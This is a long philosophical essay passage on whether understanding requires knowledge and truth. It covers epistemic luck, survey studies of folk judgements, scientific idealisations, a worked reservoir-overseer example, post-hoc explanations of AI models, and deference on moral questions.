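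Grimm argues differently about cases where a good source is surrounded by bad ones, saying that knowledge can survive in them too. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria, and only one book is right. When people are asked which child knows the capital, they choose the one whose book gave Vienna rather than answering "none of them". But if that child had first read twenty books of nonsense and believed them all, people would be less willing to say that he knew. Grimm finds that judgements about understanding shift in the same way, so the examples don't separate understanding from knowledge.

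Khalifa questions whether Nero understands much. He compares two other people at the fire. Tommy can recognise a real firefighter but would believe any explanation a real firefighter gave him. Mira can't tell real firefighters from fake ones, but she can tell a correct explanation of the fire from an incorrect one, whoever offers it. Mira clearly understands better, and Nero has shown no sign that he has this ability.

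Khalifa considers the case of an investigator called Fiona a fairer test. She examines the embers carefully and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. A grounding wire had shorted at the same moment without doing any harm. If it had started the fire, it would have left exactly the same evidence, and Fiona would still have blamed the breaker box. Her colleague Keisha notices this and concludes only that one or the other caused the fire. Khalifa thinks Keisha is the more reliable judge, since a good investigator rules out rival explanations that could easily have been true.

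This seems right about Fiona, but it doesn't entirely refute Pritchard. Khalifa is discussing the high-grade understanding found in established science, and he allows that people may have a lesser kind without being able to compare explanations. Pritchard needs to show only that some understanding can be reached by luck. Khalifa answers that if luck is compatible only with the lesser kind, lucky understanding is a poor substitute for knowledge. Anyone who has to act on an explanation has reason to agree, because with only the lesser kind, Fiona might have the wrong part repaired next time.

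### Evidence against a good source

Finnur Dellsén argued in 2017 that understanding can also survive evidence that would destroy knowledge. Suppose someone correctly explains to you how a car engine works, and you grasp the explanation. You then receive strong but misleading evidence that that person is unreliable. Dellsén thinks you no longer know how the engine works, but your understanding is as secure as before because you still grasp how it really works.

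Hills has a similar example. You have read that Napoleon was well organised, tactically astute and ruthless, and you can explain why this made him a great general. A history teacher whom you trust completely tells you that he was not one. The teacher says this only because he dislikes Napoleon. You don't know that, but you ignore him anyway. Hills says you still understand why Napoleon was great, though you no longer know why. Hannon doesn't share this intuition. He also points out that "You understand why, but you don't know why" sounds wrong, which Hills admits and tries to explain away.

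Dellsén's other case is a schoolgirl, Alice, who has failed every assignment this year. On first meeting geometry, she finds a valid proof of Pythagoras's theorem without help. Given her record, she has good reason to think that she has failed again. Dellsén says she understands the theorem without being justified in believing it. Hannon replies that her grasp of the proof is itself a justification, even though her record gives her a reason to doubt that she has grasped it.

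Hannon's reply works well for Alice, who has every step of the proof in front of her, but less well for the engine. Thinking about an account of an engine can show you that it is coherent, but to find out whether your own engine is built that way, you have to rely on your source or look under the bonnet. Dellsén may be right that the doubts leave your understanding intact, but they still give you a reason to look before you start removing parts.

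### Asking people who are not philosophers

Much of this debate appeals to what it seems natural to say, so psychologists and philosophers have asked people what they would say. *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2018) begins with a story adapted from Grimm. A blacksmith puts chestnuts on an anvil so hot that they explode, and as a game he swings his hammer to land just after each one bursts. Becky walks in and sees a chestnut shatter. She believes the hammer broke it, and she is right, but only because he swung slightly too early this time.

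The researchers gave 154 adults this story or one of three others. In one, the hammer normally breaks the chestnuts. In another, the heat breaks the chestnut and Becky is wrong. In the third, she hallucinates a scene that happens to match what is going on in front of her. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed either that Becky knew why the chestnut exploded or that she understood why.

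Environmental luck made no significant difference to the ratings for "knows" or "understands". The hallucination brought both down to about the middle of the scale. The two ratings did not differ significantly in any of the four stories. The same was true when another 46 people rated both, and when the researchers changed "why" to "that". With "that", the averages for "knows" and "understands" were 6.62 and 6.50 in the lucky environment, and 4.22 and 4.33 for the hallucination.

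Wilkenfeld and colleagues also tested the Comanche case by giving each of 82 people one of two stories. In one, a reader was reaching for one of the many inaccurate books when somebody else took it, so she settled for the only accurate one. In the other, all the books were reliable. Her luck again had no significant effect. In a final experiment, 98 people read either about an ordinary, well-researched book or about one whose author had hallucinated its contents, which by chance were true. Contrary to what Kvanvig's view predicts, the hallucination lowered agreement that the reader understood the history but had no significant effect on agreement that she knew it.

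The samples are small, with only about twenty people per story in some experiments, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. People also don't treat the two words as synonyms. In other experiments, Wilkenfeld and his co-authors found that people are more reluctant to say "understands" than "knows" when someone has little explanatory information, and that this is correlated with how willing they are to defer to that person as an expert.

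Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, wondered whether philosophical training would change the answers. They recruited some participants through philosophy blogs and had 448 usable responses. In one story, a scientist called Kate wants to find out what caused a chemical reaction. Someone has tampered with all but one of the instruments on her table, and the others would wrongly point to hydrogen. She happens to pick up the good one and correctly concludes that the cause was oxygen. In the comparison story, all the instruments work. A second pair of stories had the same structure. The average ratings for the two pairs together, again out of seven, were:

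| Participants | Understands why: luck | Understands why: no luck | Knows that: luck | Knows that: no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less training in philosophy | 5.58 | 5.60 | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Master's or PhD in philosophy | 5.35 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 5.49 |
| Self-rated experts in epistemology | 4.64 | 5.85 | 3.55 | 5.38 |

The second row seems to match Pritchard's position, since luck lowered the ratings of Kate's knowledge but not of her understanding. However, the effect of luck on the knowledge ratings did not differ significantly between people with more and less training. Luck lowered both ratings among the specialists, as Grimm would expect, but there were only 24 of them, and they are also counted in the rows above. Carter and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have absorbed the traditional view that understanding is knowledge of causes.

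Support for lucky understanding is therefore mixed. Most people say that someone can understand despite environmental luck, which is half of what Pritchard needs. But people without much philosophical training tend to say that the person also knows, so their judgements give no reason to think that understanding differs from knowledge.

### A gauge that is right by accident

Kate's position is close to that of a reservoir overseer who relies on a river gauge. Suppose the overseer follows the model of the lake perfectly, but the forecast inflow of 700 cubic metres a second depends on a single gauge that jammed yesterday and has shown the same reading since. By coincidence, the forecast is right. She calculates a rise of 1.73 m and approves a release of 500 cubic metres a second, and the dam holds.

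Her luck is intervening, but it affects only one number. *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding* distinguishes luck in a single belief from luck in the whole structure of relations that a person grasps, and argues that only luck in the structure threatens understanding. The overseer's grasp of how the rise depends on inflow, release, time and area does not depend on the gauge. Her picture of the lake would be right only by luck if, unknown to her, a tunnel below the gauge normally brought in another 60 cubic metres a second from the next valley and happened to be closed for repairs this week. With the tunnel open, the same plan would raise the lake by 2.25 m and overtop the dam.

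With the jammed gauge and no tunnel, she understands the reservoir, but that is not enough to entitle her to approve the release. She understands that releasing 500 is enough if 700 comes in. To open the gates on that basis, she must also assume that about 700 will come in, and nothing in her understanding of the lake supports this. If the storm had brought 770, a working gauge could have warned her. With the jammed one, she would have approved the same release, and the dam would have overtopped after about 41 hours.

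In 2008, Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Suppose you sell a ticket in a large lottery for a penny, reasoning that it will lose and a penny is better than nothing. This is terrible reasoning even if the ticket does lose. On their view, the fault is that you didn't know it would. By the same rule, the overseer shouldn't have relied on 700 coming, because she didn't know that it was.

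The main objection is that people often act reasonably on things they don't know. A jammed gauge showing a plausible number looks just like a working one. If an engineer had inspected the gauge last week and its readings had matched the lake's behaviour for years, any careful overseer would have trusted it. It seems harsh to say that she did something wrong. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that she broke the rule but has an excellent excuse. Their critics think that someone who reasoned faultlessly doesn't need an excuse, and that a well-supported belief is enough to act on.

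The objection is strong, but it doesn't help an overseer who never asked where the 700 came from. She has neither knowledge nor a well-supported belief about the inflow, and her skill with the model doesn't make up for that. She also needs grounds for trusting the inputs, whether or not those grounds must amount to knowledge.

She doesn't need to know the exact inflow, which nobody can know before the storm ends. A release of 500 is safe only if the inflow stays below about 731, while a release of 600 is safe up to about 831, nearly 19% above the forecast. If she has good evidence from rainfall records that the inflow will stay below 831, but none that it will stay below 731, she has grounds to believe that 600 will protect the dam.

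Her understanding also lets her check the gauge. If 700 is coming in and 500 going out, the lake should rise about 22 cm in the first six hours. At an inflow of 770, it would rise about 29 cm. If she saw the larger rise and found the gates working properly, she would have reason to distrust the forecast, and about 35 hours to act before the water reached the crest. Raising the release to 550 straight away would still save the dam.

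## Useful falsehoods: ideal gases and circular orbits

Even with a working gauge, the overseer who grasps how the lake rises relies on a formula that is not strictly true, since it treats the lake as a box with vertical sides and the inflow as steady. Knowledge requires truth, so philosophers who think understanding is a kind of knowledge have to explain how the overseer could understand the reservoir through this formula. The same problem arises with physicists, who use a law that no gas exactly obeys to explain how gases behave.

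### How falsehoods help scientists

Physicists write the ideal gas law as PV = nRT, where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. The law explains, for example, why halving the volume of a gas at the same temperature doubles its pressure. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no room and neither attract nor repel one another, which isn't true of any real molecule.

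The resulting error is often tiny. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation, which is more accurate because it allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For the same gas at the same temperature in a one-litre container, the law gives 24.9 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 22.4 bar, a difference of about 11%.

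Doyle, Egan and colleagues write in *Non-Factive Understanding* that how to interpret this law is arguably the main point of contention in the dispute over whether understanding requires truth. Catherine Elgin, who did much to start the dispute, argues in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007) that a factive account of understanding, which requires truth, is too restrictive because modern science depends on models and idealisations that are strictly false.

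The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two more of Elgin's cases. Copernicus held that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers now say only that the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other. Each step improved people's understanding of the planets, although the earlier theories were false and nobody claims that the current one is the final truth. The other case is a young child who believes that humans descended from apes. Elgin says that, on the more sophisticated view, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. (Many biologists would call that ancestor an ape too, but any simplification that children learn would make the same point.) The child still has some grasp of evolution and understands it better than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve.

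One reason falsehoods help is that the full truth can take too much effort to grasp. Zagzebski's example is the rule that an object falling in a vacuum speeds up by 32 feet per second every second. This is not quite true, because it ignores the pull of everything except the Earth. A rule that included the Moon, the Sun and every nearby mountain would be far more complicated, and Zagzebski thinks that for most purposes the simple rule gives people more understanding.

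In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin goes further and argues that scientists should leave out many details even when they could handle them, because too much information hides patterns. One of her examples is a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Nobody knows how to solve the full equations for its flow, but near the breaking point the water is so much longer than it is wide that physicists can treat it as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The simplified equations show why drops of different liquids have the same shape as they break off. Elgin says that even a complete calculation for each drop, including the size and shape of the tap, would not reveal this pattern or show that gravity is irrelevant to it. She compares good models to telescopes, which extend normal sight, rather than to spectacles, which correct a defect.

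The box formula also makes it easy to see that the lake's rise depends on the difference between inflow and release. A detailed simulation that follows the water at thousands of points around the lake might predict the rise more accurately, but an overseer who saw only the output could easily miss this dependence.

### How much has to be true?

Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, distinguish three views of how true a person's beliefs about a subject must be for her to understand it. On the strong view, all of them must be true, so an expert who is wrong about one minor point doesn't understand her field. On the weak view, none of them has to be true. Carter and Gordon object that a coherent delusion would then count as understanding. Also, if all the books a friend had read about quantum mechanics were shams, it would make no sense to deny on those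 grounds that he understands it.

They associate Elgin with the weak view, but this objection doesn't seem to apply to her. In *True Enough* (2017), she denies that truth is the only acceptable tether between a theory and the phenomena it concerns, but she still requires a tether, and a delusion has none.

Like Kvanvig, Carter and Gordon prefer the moderate view that understanding a subject requires true central beliefs about it but allows false peripheral ones. Elgin's cases seem to be a problem for this view, since the circular orbit seems central to Copernicus's theory and descent from apes seems central to the child's. But one could say that Copernicus's central belief was that the Earth is a planet going round the Sun, and that the circles were a detail. Carter and Gordon acknowledge that the moderate view needs a principled way to tell central beliefs from peripheral ones, but they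 don't offer one. Without it, Kvanvig's defenders could dismiss any counterexample by calling the false part peripheral.

Wilkenfeld suggests that practical purposes determine which beliefs are central. This works well for orbits. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky because the Earth, on a shorter and faster path, is overtaking it. A person who grasps this understands the backward motion, even if she thinks the paths are circles. But the distance between Mars and the Sun varies by about 9% either side of its average, so an engineer sending a spacecraft to Mars could not treat the planet's orbit as a circle centred on the Sun.

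It also matters what the person is supposed to understand. Carter and Gordon imagine Helena, a student who masters Ptolemy's theory that the Sun and planets go round the Earth. She knows the theory is false, so she believes only that the Sun goes round the Earth according to Ptolemy, and that belief is true. Carter and Gordon add that if Helena believed the theory, she would not understand even the theory. This seems wrong, because it implies that Ptolemy didn't understand his own theory. Still, understanding a theory is different from understanding what the theory is about. An overseer could master the box formula without knowing how closely the lake resembles a box.

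### Accepting without believing

Pritchard replies to Elgin that scientists can use an idealisation without believing it. They can accept it, which means reasoning and acting on it whether or not they think it is true. A physicist who accepts the ideal gas law knows that molecules attract one another. She has no false beliefs about them, so her use of the law is no reason to deny that understanding requires true beliefs. A physicist who thought the law was literally true would understand gases less well than one who knew it was an idealisation.

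Elgin agrees that accepting the law doesn't require believing it. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her own theory replaces belief with acceptance, and what people accept has to be "true enough". The remaining disagreement is about whether the falsehood is part of the physicist's understanding or merely helps her to reach it. An overseer can leave that open, but the difference between accepting and believing matters a great deal to her. If she merely accepts that the inflow is steady, she knows to ask about the storm, which she would have no reason to do if she believed it.

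People can also grasp a theory that they reject. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, describes Stella, a creationist who teaches advanced classes on evolution and whose colleagues admire her grasp of how the theory holds together. Gordon uses Stella to cast doubt on Elgin's view that understanding an account requires endorsing it. An overseer might likewise follow every step of a flood model but be convinced that it is wrong about her river. She may understand the model as well as anyone, but if she approved a release based on it, she would be acting on reasoning that she rejects.

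Pritchard's reply doesn't cover Copernicus or the child, because they believed the false statements. They seem to have understood something, since much of what they believed was true, but less than a modern astronomer or biologist does. In *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019), Baumberger treats understanding as a matter of degree. A person must first be sufficiently committed to a theory of the subject. How well she then understands the subject depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. She can do well on one of these and badly on another, as an overseer might if he could calculate easily with the box formula but had no evidence about the shape of the lake.

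Baumberger adds that context determines how much understanding is enough to say that someone simply "understands". Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, agrees, though he measures degrees of understanding by how close a person is to complete and well-connected knowledge. In his example, which resembles Elgin's, primary school teachers discussing an exam might happily say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but a committee choosing a professor of biology would deny it. On Kelp's view, the threshold depends on the tasks that matter in the context. An overseer's task is to decide whether an action should go ahead, so she should worry only about falsehoods that could lead her to decide wrongly.

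### Falsehoods that show what makes no difference

Michael Strevens thinks some falsehoods are harmless because a good idealisation distorts only factors that make no difference to what the scientist is trying to explain. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes his term for these factors, "explanatory irrelevancies". When physicists deliberately set the attraction between molecules to zero, they are indicating, correctly, that it hardly affects the pressure of a thin, warm gas.

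Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes how physicists can check it. They can write the gas law in a longer form, the virial equation:

PV ÷ nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature, and they account for the forces between molecules. In a thin gas, n/V is small, so the extra terms almost vanish and leave the ideal gas law. In a dense gas, the extra terms are too large to ignore, and physicists need a different equation.

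Strevens faces two main objections. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that scientists can't separate the accurate parts of a model from the inaccurate ones, because the assumptions interact and together misrepresent most features of the thing being modelled. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, emphasises that scientists often set a factor aside because it is incidental to their interests. Game theorists, for example, explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. A biologist could replace this assumption with the real genetics of one species. Her explanation would be more accurate, but it would no longer show the pattern that the species shares with others. Potochnik argues that if scientists wanted only truth, they would not keep using idealised explanations when more accurate ones are available.

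She still thinks the ideal gas law should be approximately true of a gas it explains, though the assumptions behind the law need not be. She also notes that each side of the debate now accepts much of what the other says.

The difference between Strevens and Potochnik matters more for approval than for science. A biologist can choose which pattern to study, but an overseer can't ignore something that might flood a town just because it doesn't interest her. Even if Strevens is wrong about science in general, his standard suits her better. She should leave out only what makes no difference to the outcome she is deciding about.

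### Two falsehoods about a lake

Consider the vertical walls first. Suppose that the banks actually slope, so that the lake covers 20 square kilometres at its present level and 22 at the crest, 2.0 m higher. The water needed to raise the lake by h metres, in millions of cubic metres, is then:

volume = 20h + h²/2

With 700 cubic metres a second coming in for 48 hours and 500 going out, the lake gains 34.56 million cubic metres. Treating the lake as a box gives a rise of 1.73 m, while the true rise is 1.66 m. The plan fails at an inflow of about 743 cubic metres a second, rather than the 731 calculated for a box. The error is on the safe side for the dam, because whenever the calculated rise is below 2.0 m, the true rise is lower still.

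The error is not safe for everybody. At an inflow of 735, the overseer would wrongly conclude that a release of 500 was too small, and she might release extra water onto the people downstream. The error is also dangerous when the lake is falling. Suppose that in a drought she is asked to release 40 million cubic metres, and a town draws its water through a pipe 2.05 m below the surface. If the lake were a box, the level would fall by 2.0 m and the pipe would stay under water. If the banks keep the same slope below the surface, the lake's area shrinks as the level falls, so the lake drops by 2.11 m and the town's supply fails.

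Treating the inflow as steady can be fatal even in the original storm. Suppose that 1,000 cubic metres a second come in for the first 24 hours and 400 for the next 24. The average is 700, exactly as forecast, but on the first day:

rise = (1,000 − 500) × 86,400 ÷ 20,000,000 = 2.16 m

The water passes the crest after about 22 hours. Sloping banks would reduce the rise to 2.05 m, which is still too much. Here are four storms with the same average inflow and a release of 500, treating the lake as a box:

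| Inflow on day one (m³/s) | Inflow on day two (m³/s) | Change in level after day one (m) | Change in level after day two (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 700 | +0.86 | +1.73 | Holds |
| 900 | 500 | +1.73 | +1.73 | Holds |
| 400 | 1,000 | −0.43 | +1.73 | Holds |
| 1,000 | 400 | +2.16 | – | Overtops after about 22 hours |

An overseer who put the average into her formula would get 1.73 m for every storm. In the first three, this is also the highest level the lake reaches. For the last, she needed to look at the first day separately, and a release of 600 that day would have kept the rise to 1.73 m.

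The reservoir example suggests testing any simplified account an overseer relies on by checking whether its falsehood could change her verdict and whether she knows the limits within which it works. In the original storm, assuming vertical walls could not lead her to approve a plan that would overtop the dam, but assuming steady inflow could, unless she has reason to think the first day's inflow will stay below about 963. She also needs to know the limits of each assumption, or she may use the same formula in the drought.

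The two falsehoods can interact, as one would expect from the objection about separating a model's parts. If 980 came in on the first day and 420 on the second, the box calculation would give a first-day rise of 2.07 m, enough to overtop the dam. The true rise, with sloping banks, would be 1.98 m, and the dam would just hold. So the overseer has to know about the banks to find out whether the uneven inflow matters in this storm.

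She can often apply the test without knowing the full truth, so the simplification is still useful to her. She can work out how large the error could be without removing it. For example, she can know that the lake gets wider as it fills without a survey of the banks, and she can work out how wet the first day would have to be without an hourly forecast. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, defend a related view about physics, that scientists can justify using an idealised model without completely reversing its idealisations.

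### Simplified explanations of AI models

Some AI models are so complex that even their developers can't follow how they reach a decision, so researchers build simpler models to explain them. A well-known method called LIME explains one decision at a time. Suppose a bank's AI model refuses someone a loan. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a weighted sum that gives roughly the same answers for similar applications. The largest weights show which features mattered most, such as the applicant's debts.

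Critics say this is a rationalisation, not an explanation. The weighted sum works differently from the bank's model, and the two sometimes disagree. If they always agreed, the bank could use the weighted sum instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts what the critics say about how LIME works, but replies that the ideal gas law also misdescribes its subject and is sometimes inaccurate. Like the law, a LIME explanation is simple enough to follow and sets unimportant factors to zero. For a model that labels pictures of cats, LIME might grey out everything except the cat's face, which shows that the rest of the picture made no important difference to the label. If it greyed out the cat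 and left the background, a developer would know that something was wrong with the model.

The comparison works only if the factors that LIME sets to zero are unimportant. Sullivan illustrates the danger with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing power, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but they let nitrogen from farms spread much further. This false assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it.

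Sullivan proposes several ways to check an explanation of an AI model. A strict one requires the simplified model and the original to give the same output for every input. Another is to remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the original model still makes the same decision. Researchers could also accept either result if it holds with high enough probability. That might be enough for finding bugs, but not for a person who wants to know the actual reason she didn't get a loan.

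Existing methods don't do very well. Sullivan reports that in one comparison the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and that other researchers produced LIME explanations that hid the most important feature. When she wrote, she knew of no experiment that tested the effect of removing the supposedly irrelevant features.

An overseer also needs to know when an explanation's predictions differ from the system's recommendations. Suppose an explanation of a flood-control system mentions only the total inflow, and correctly predicts the system's recommendation in 17 of 20 past storms. If the other three were the storms in which most of the water came on the first day, the explanation would fail when the overseer most needed it.

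Other methods state a small change that would have reversed the decision. Their supporters say these statements can't be false, because they come from the original model. Sullivan replies that somebody still has to choose which of many possible changes to mention. For instance, an overseer who hears only that the plan fails above 731 learns nothing about a longer storm.

The audience matters too. Sullivan thinks the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its users generally know enough physics to see where the idealisations are. Many people who receive explanations of AI models know little about machine learning, so they may mistake a simplification, such as a zero on a chart, for a finding about the model and not know where the explanation stops holding.

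*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can gain insight from simplified explanations of AI models if they acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and test them rigorously. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) identifies a problem that would remain even if the explanations were perfect. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. A reliable model with a faithful explanation may still work differently from the part of the world it predicts.

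For example, suppose an AI model predicts the inflow to a reservoir accurately, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies heavily on the river's temperature. Melting snow makes the river cold and high, so cold water is a good predictor of a flood, but it doesn't cause one. If a new power station upstream warmed the river, the model might miss the next flood.

Oh and Jin accept that people can reasonably rely on a model's predictions without knowing how the world produces the outcome. They think that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world, but that scientists need other evidence to test them, such as established theory or an experiment. An overseer who learned that the model relied on the river's temperature would still have to ask a hydrologist how the temperature was related to the flood.

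## Taking someone's word on a moral question

There is nothing odd about an overseer asking a hydrologist about river temperatures and believing his answer. Suppose she also asks him whether it would be right to flood some farms to make the dam safer, and takes his word on that too. She is now deferring on a moral question, which means adopting his judgement because it is his, without weighing the reasons for it. Many philosophers think something is wrong with this, even if he is right.

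The best-known example comes from Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a normally reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Suppose that eating meat really is wrong and that Eleanor gives it up. She seems to know that it is wrong, and she acts rightly, yet many people find her behaviour troubling. They would not mind if she had asked her friend only a factual question, such as whether fish feel pain.

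Hills (2013) points out in *Moral Testimony* that doubts about reliability can't explain why Eleanor should make up her own mind, because they apply just as much to her own judgement. These doubts arise because there are no diplomas in moral expertise and people disagree about morality. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Even if everyone knew that the app was reliable, he thinks, there would be something less than ideal about a person who simply believed all its answers.

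### Acting for the right reasons

Hills's explanation is that Eleanor has moral knowledge without moral understanding. Moral understanding means understanding why a moral truth is true, and Hills thinks it takes the same six abilities as understanding why a house burned down. Eleanor probably couldn't say whether it is also wrong to eat mussels, or eggs from a neighbour's hens.

That will cause her difficulty at her next meal, but Hills thinks what she has already done also lacks something. Immanuel Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth, meaning it is right and done for the right reasons. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to. He may mean well, but he is responding to what he was told rather than to whatever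 makes honesty right. Eleanor is likewise responding to her friend rather than to the animals.

Howell doubts this part of the explanation. Bobby and Sally might both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally does it because lying is wrong. Sally's reason seems good even though she got it from the priest, and Eleanor could be like Sally. Hills can answer that "because it is wrong" is still not what makes lying wrong. But if Sally's reason isn't good enough, many decent people who have never asked why lying is wrong are not acting for the right reasons either.

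Julia Markovits objects that advice can itself be a good reason. If a doctor tells you to take a medicine, you have a good reason to take it, and if you take it for that reason, you seem to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to distinguish your action from the doctor's. The doctor is responding to evidence that the medicine works and you are responding to the doctor, though this difference gives you no reason to refuse the medicine.

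Robert Hopkins proposes a stricter requirement. According to Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hopkins thinks that Eleanor's friend can give her moral knowledge but that she may not use it, because morality requires people to grasp for themselves why moral claims are true. Hopkins offers this as the best form of the case against moral testimony and leaves open whether it succeeds. Such a rule would be hard to accept without exceptions, because it would require Eleanor to set aside something she knows, and she might go on doing wrong as a result.

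Eleanor's friend could have given her a reason, such as the suffering of animals on farms. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that people can learn moral reasons from others and then act for those reasons. Hills accepts that Eleanor could learn the reason this way but denies that she would then understand it. Boyd thinks that a cooperative conversation can provide understanding as well, in which case Eleanor's mistake was to stop listening too soon.

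Understanding also helps people justify themselves to others. If a cattle farmer asks Eleanor why she thinks his work is wrong, she can only name her friend. Howell thinks someone who can defend a moral claim only by pointing to an authority has failed the person who asked, even if the claim is true.

### Character

Howell thinks understanding isn't all that matters. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel has to ask the app whether causing needless pain is bad, but once he has a few such answers he can work out the rest and explain it at length. Howell contrasts him with Ursula, who is poor at explaining herself and can't follow sophisticated moral arguments, but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel has all six abilities on Hills's list and Ursula lacks four of them, yet Howell finds something admirable in Ursula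 that Urkel lacks.

Howell explains the difference in terms of virtue. Generous people give reliably, believe that they should, and are glad to do it, and each of these strengthens the others. Someone who learned from the app that he ought to help the needy would have only the belief. He might feel no urge to act on it, or he might give the money and resent the loss. So Howell thinks the fault lies in the person, not in the act of deferring. He allows that people should perhaps almost always defer when finding the answer for themselves would be very burdensome.

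Hills replies that moral beliefs can be cut off from feeling no matter how people form them. Someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right but not care very much. Taking a good adviser's word might also be a first step towards virtue, with the feelings coming later.

Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, accordingly thinks that how a person keeps a moral belief matters more than how she first forms it. Suppose you tell me that arctic foxes range over hundreds of miles and that hunting them to extinction would be wrong. If I still believe the claim about their range twenty years later only because you said so, nobody will be disappointed in me. But by then I should have found my own reason for believing that it would be wrong to wipe them out. On this view, Eleanor's conversation with her friend was a reasonable start, provided she kept thinking about the question.

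### In defence of asking

Other philosophers see little problem with taking someone's word on a moral question. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that people rely on moral advice all the time and are often right to. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer, to pay more than hers. They may know that his parents would happily agree and still not know whether it is fair to ask. They ask a friend, because they stand to gain if it is fair and so have reason to distrust their own judgement.

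Hills does not object to advice that people weigh for themselves. But Sliwa thinks that if Tom and Sara kept weighing the question after their friend had answered it, they might only talk themselves into asking for the money. The friend may also be better at noticing unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading an X-ray, which takes practice, and suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more of it.

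Sliwa explains the troubling examples in other ways. Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is appalling that Sam needs to ask, but he should, since he doesn't know the answer. Eleanor's question is harder, and thoughtful people disagree about it. Had she asked a different but equally sensible friend, she might have believed the opposite. She is like the owner of a painting who hears that experts disagree about whether it is a real Monet and believes the first expert she meets. Sliwa concludes that the mistake is trusting one person on a disputed question, whether or not the question is moral.

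Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, objects that this leaves little room for moral testimony. If there is something wrong with asking about both obvious and controversial matters, it is unclear when anyone may ask. The example of Tom and Sara is a fair answer, because their question is neither obvious nor publicly disputed. Fileva has a better objection, though. Nobody will think worse of me if I let you work out the tip in a restaurant because I can't be bothered, but I can't hand over a moral decision for the same reason. She therefore defends only a presumption against moral deference, which a good enough reason can overturn.

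High stakes can provide such a reason. David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty, at least when all else is equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. This duty can require them to defer to someone who is more likely to be right. As Knutzen says, refusing may be reckless. Usually someone else bears the risk. A surgeon who insists on settling a hard ethical question alone, when she knows a colleague has better judgement, may be protecting the moral worth of her own actions, but her patient will suffer if she is wrong.

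Enoch still thinks there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and he traces the unease to emotion. In his view, people want others to be moved by the suffering itself, not merely by the information that something wrong is happening. Fileva doubts this explanation, because someone can judge that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without feeling much, and nobody thinks that judgement improper.

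Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, denies there is anything to explain away. In his example, a poor cousin from the country asks to stay with you while he interviews for a job. Your flat is tiny. You could offer him the floor, find a friend with a spare couch, or pay for a hotel, which would be a strain. You can't tell whether generosity requires the hotel, so you ask Gina, who you know is an excellent judge of generosity. She says it doesn't, and you believe her, although you can't see why she is right.

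Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better to understand. But suppose you can't, however hard you try. Guessing or doing nothing instead of believing Gina wouldn't help you understand either. So the value of understanding gives you no reason against believing her, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. If you could have worked the answer out and didn't bother, people might criticise you for that, but they could make the same criticism if you had guessed.

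This is convincing when understanding is out of reach. It is less convincing in the case of Eleanor, who could have thought about meat and chose not to. Sreenivasan can say that her fault was failing to think, rather than deferring, but she is at fault either way. Hills accepts that some people should defer. She compares them to people who can't stop at one glass of wine and would do better to have none, even though a temperate person would have one.

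### What moral understanding is for

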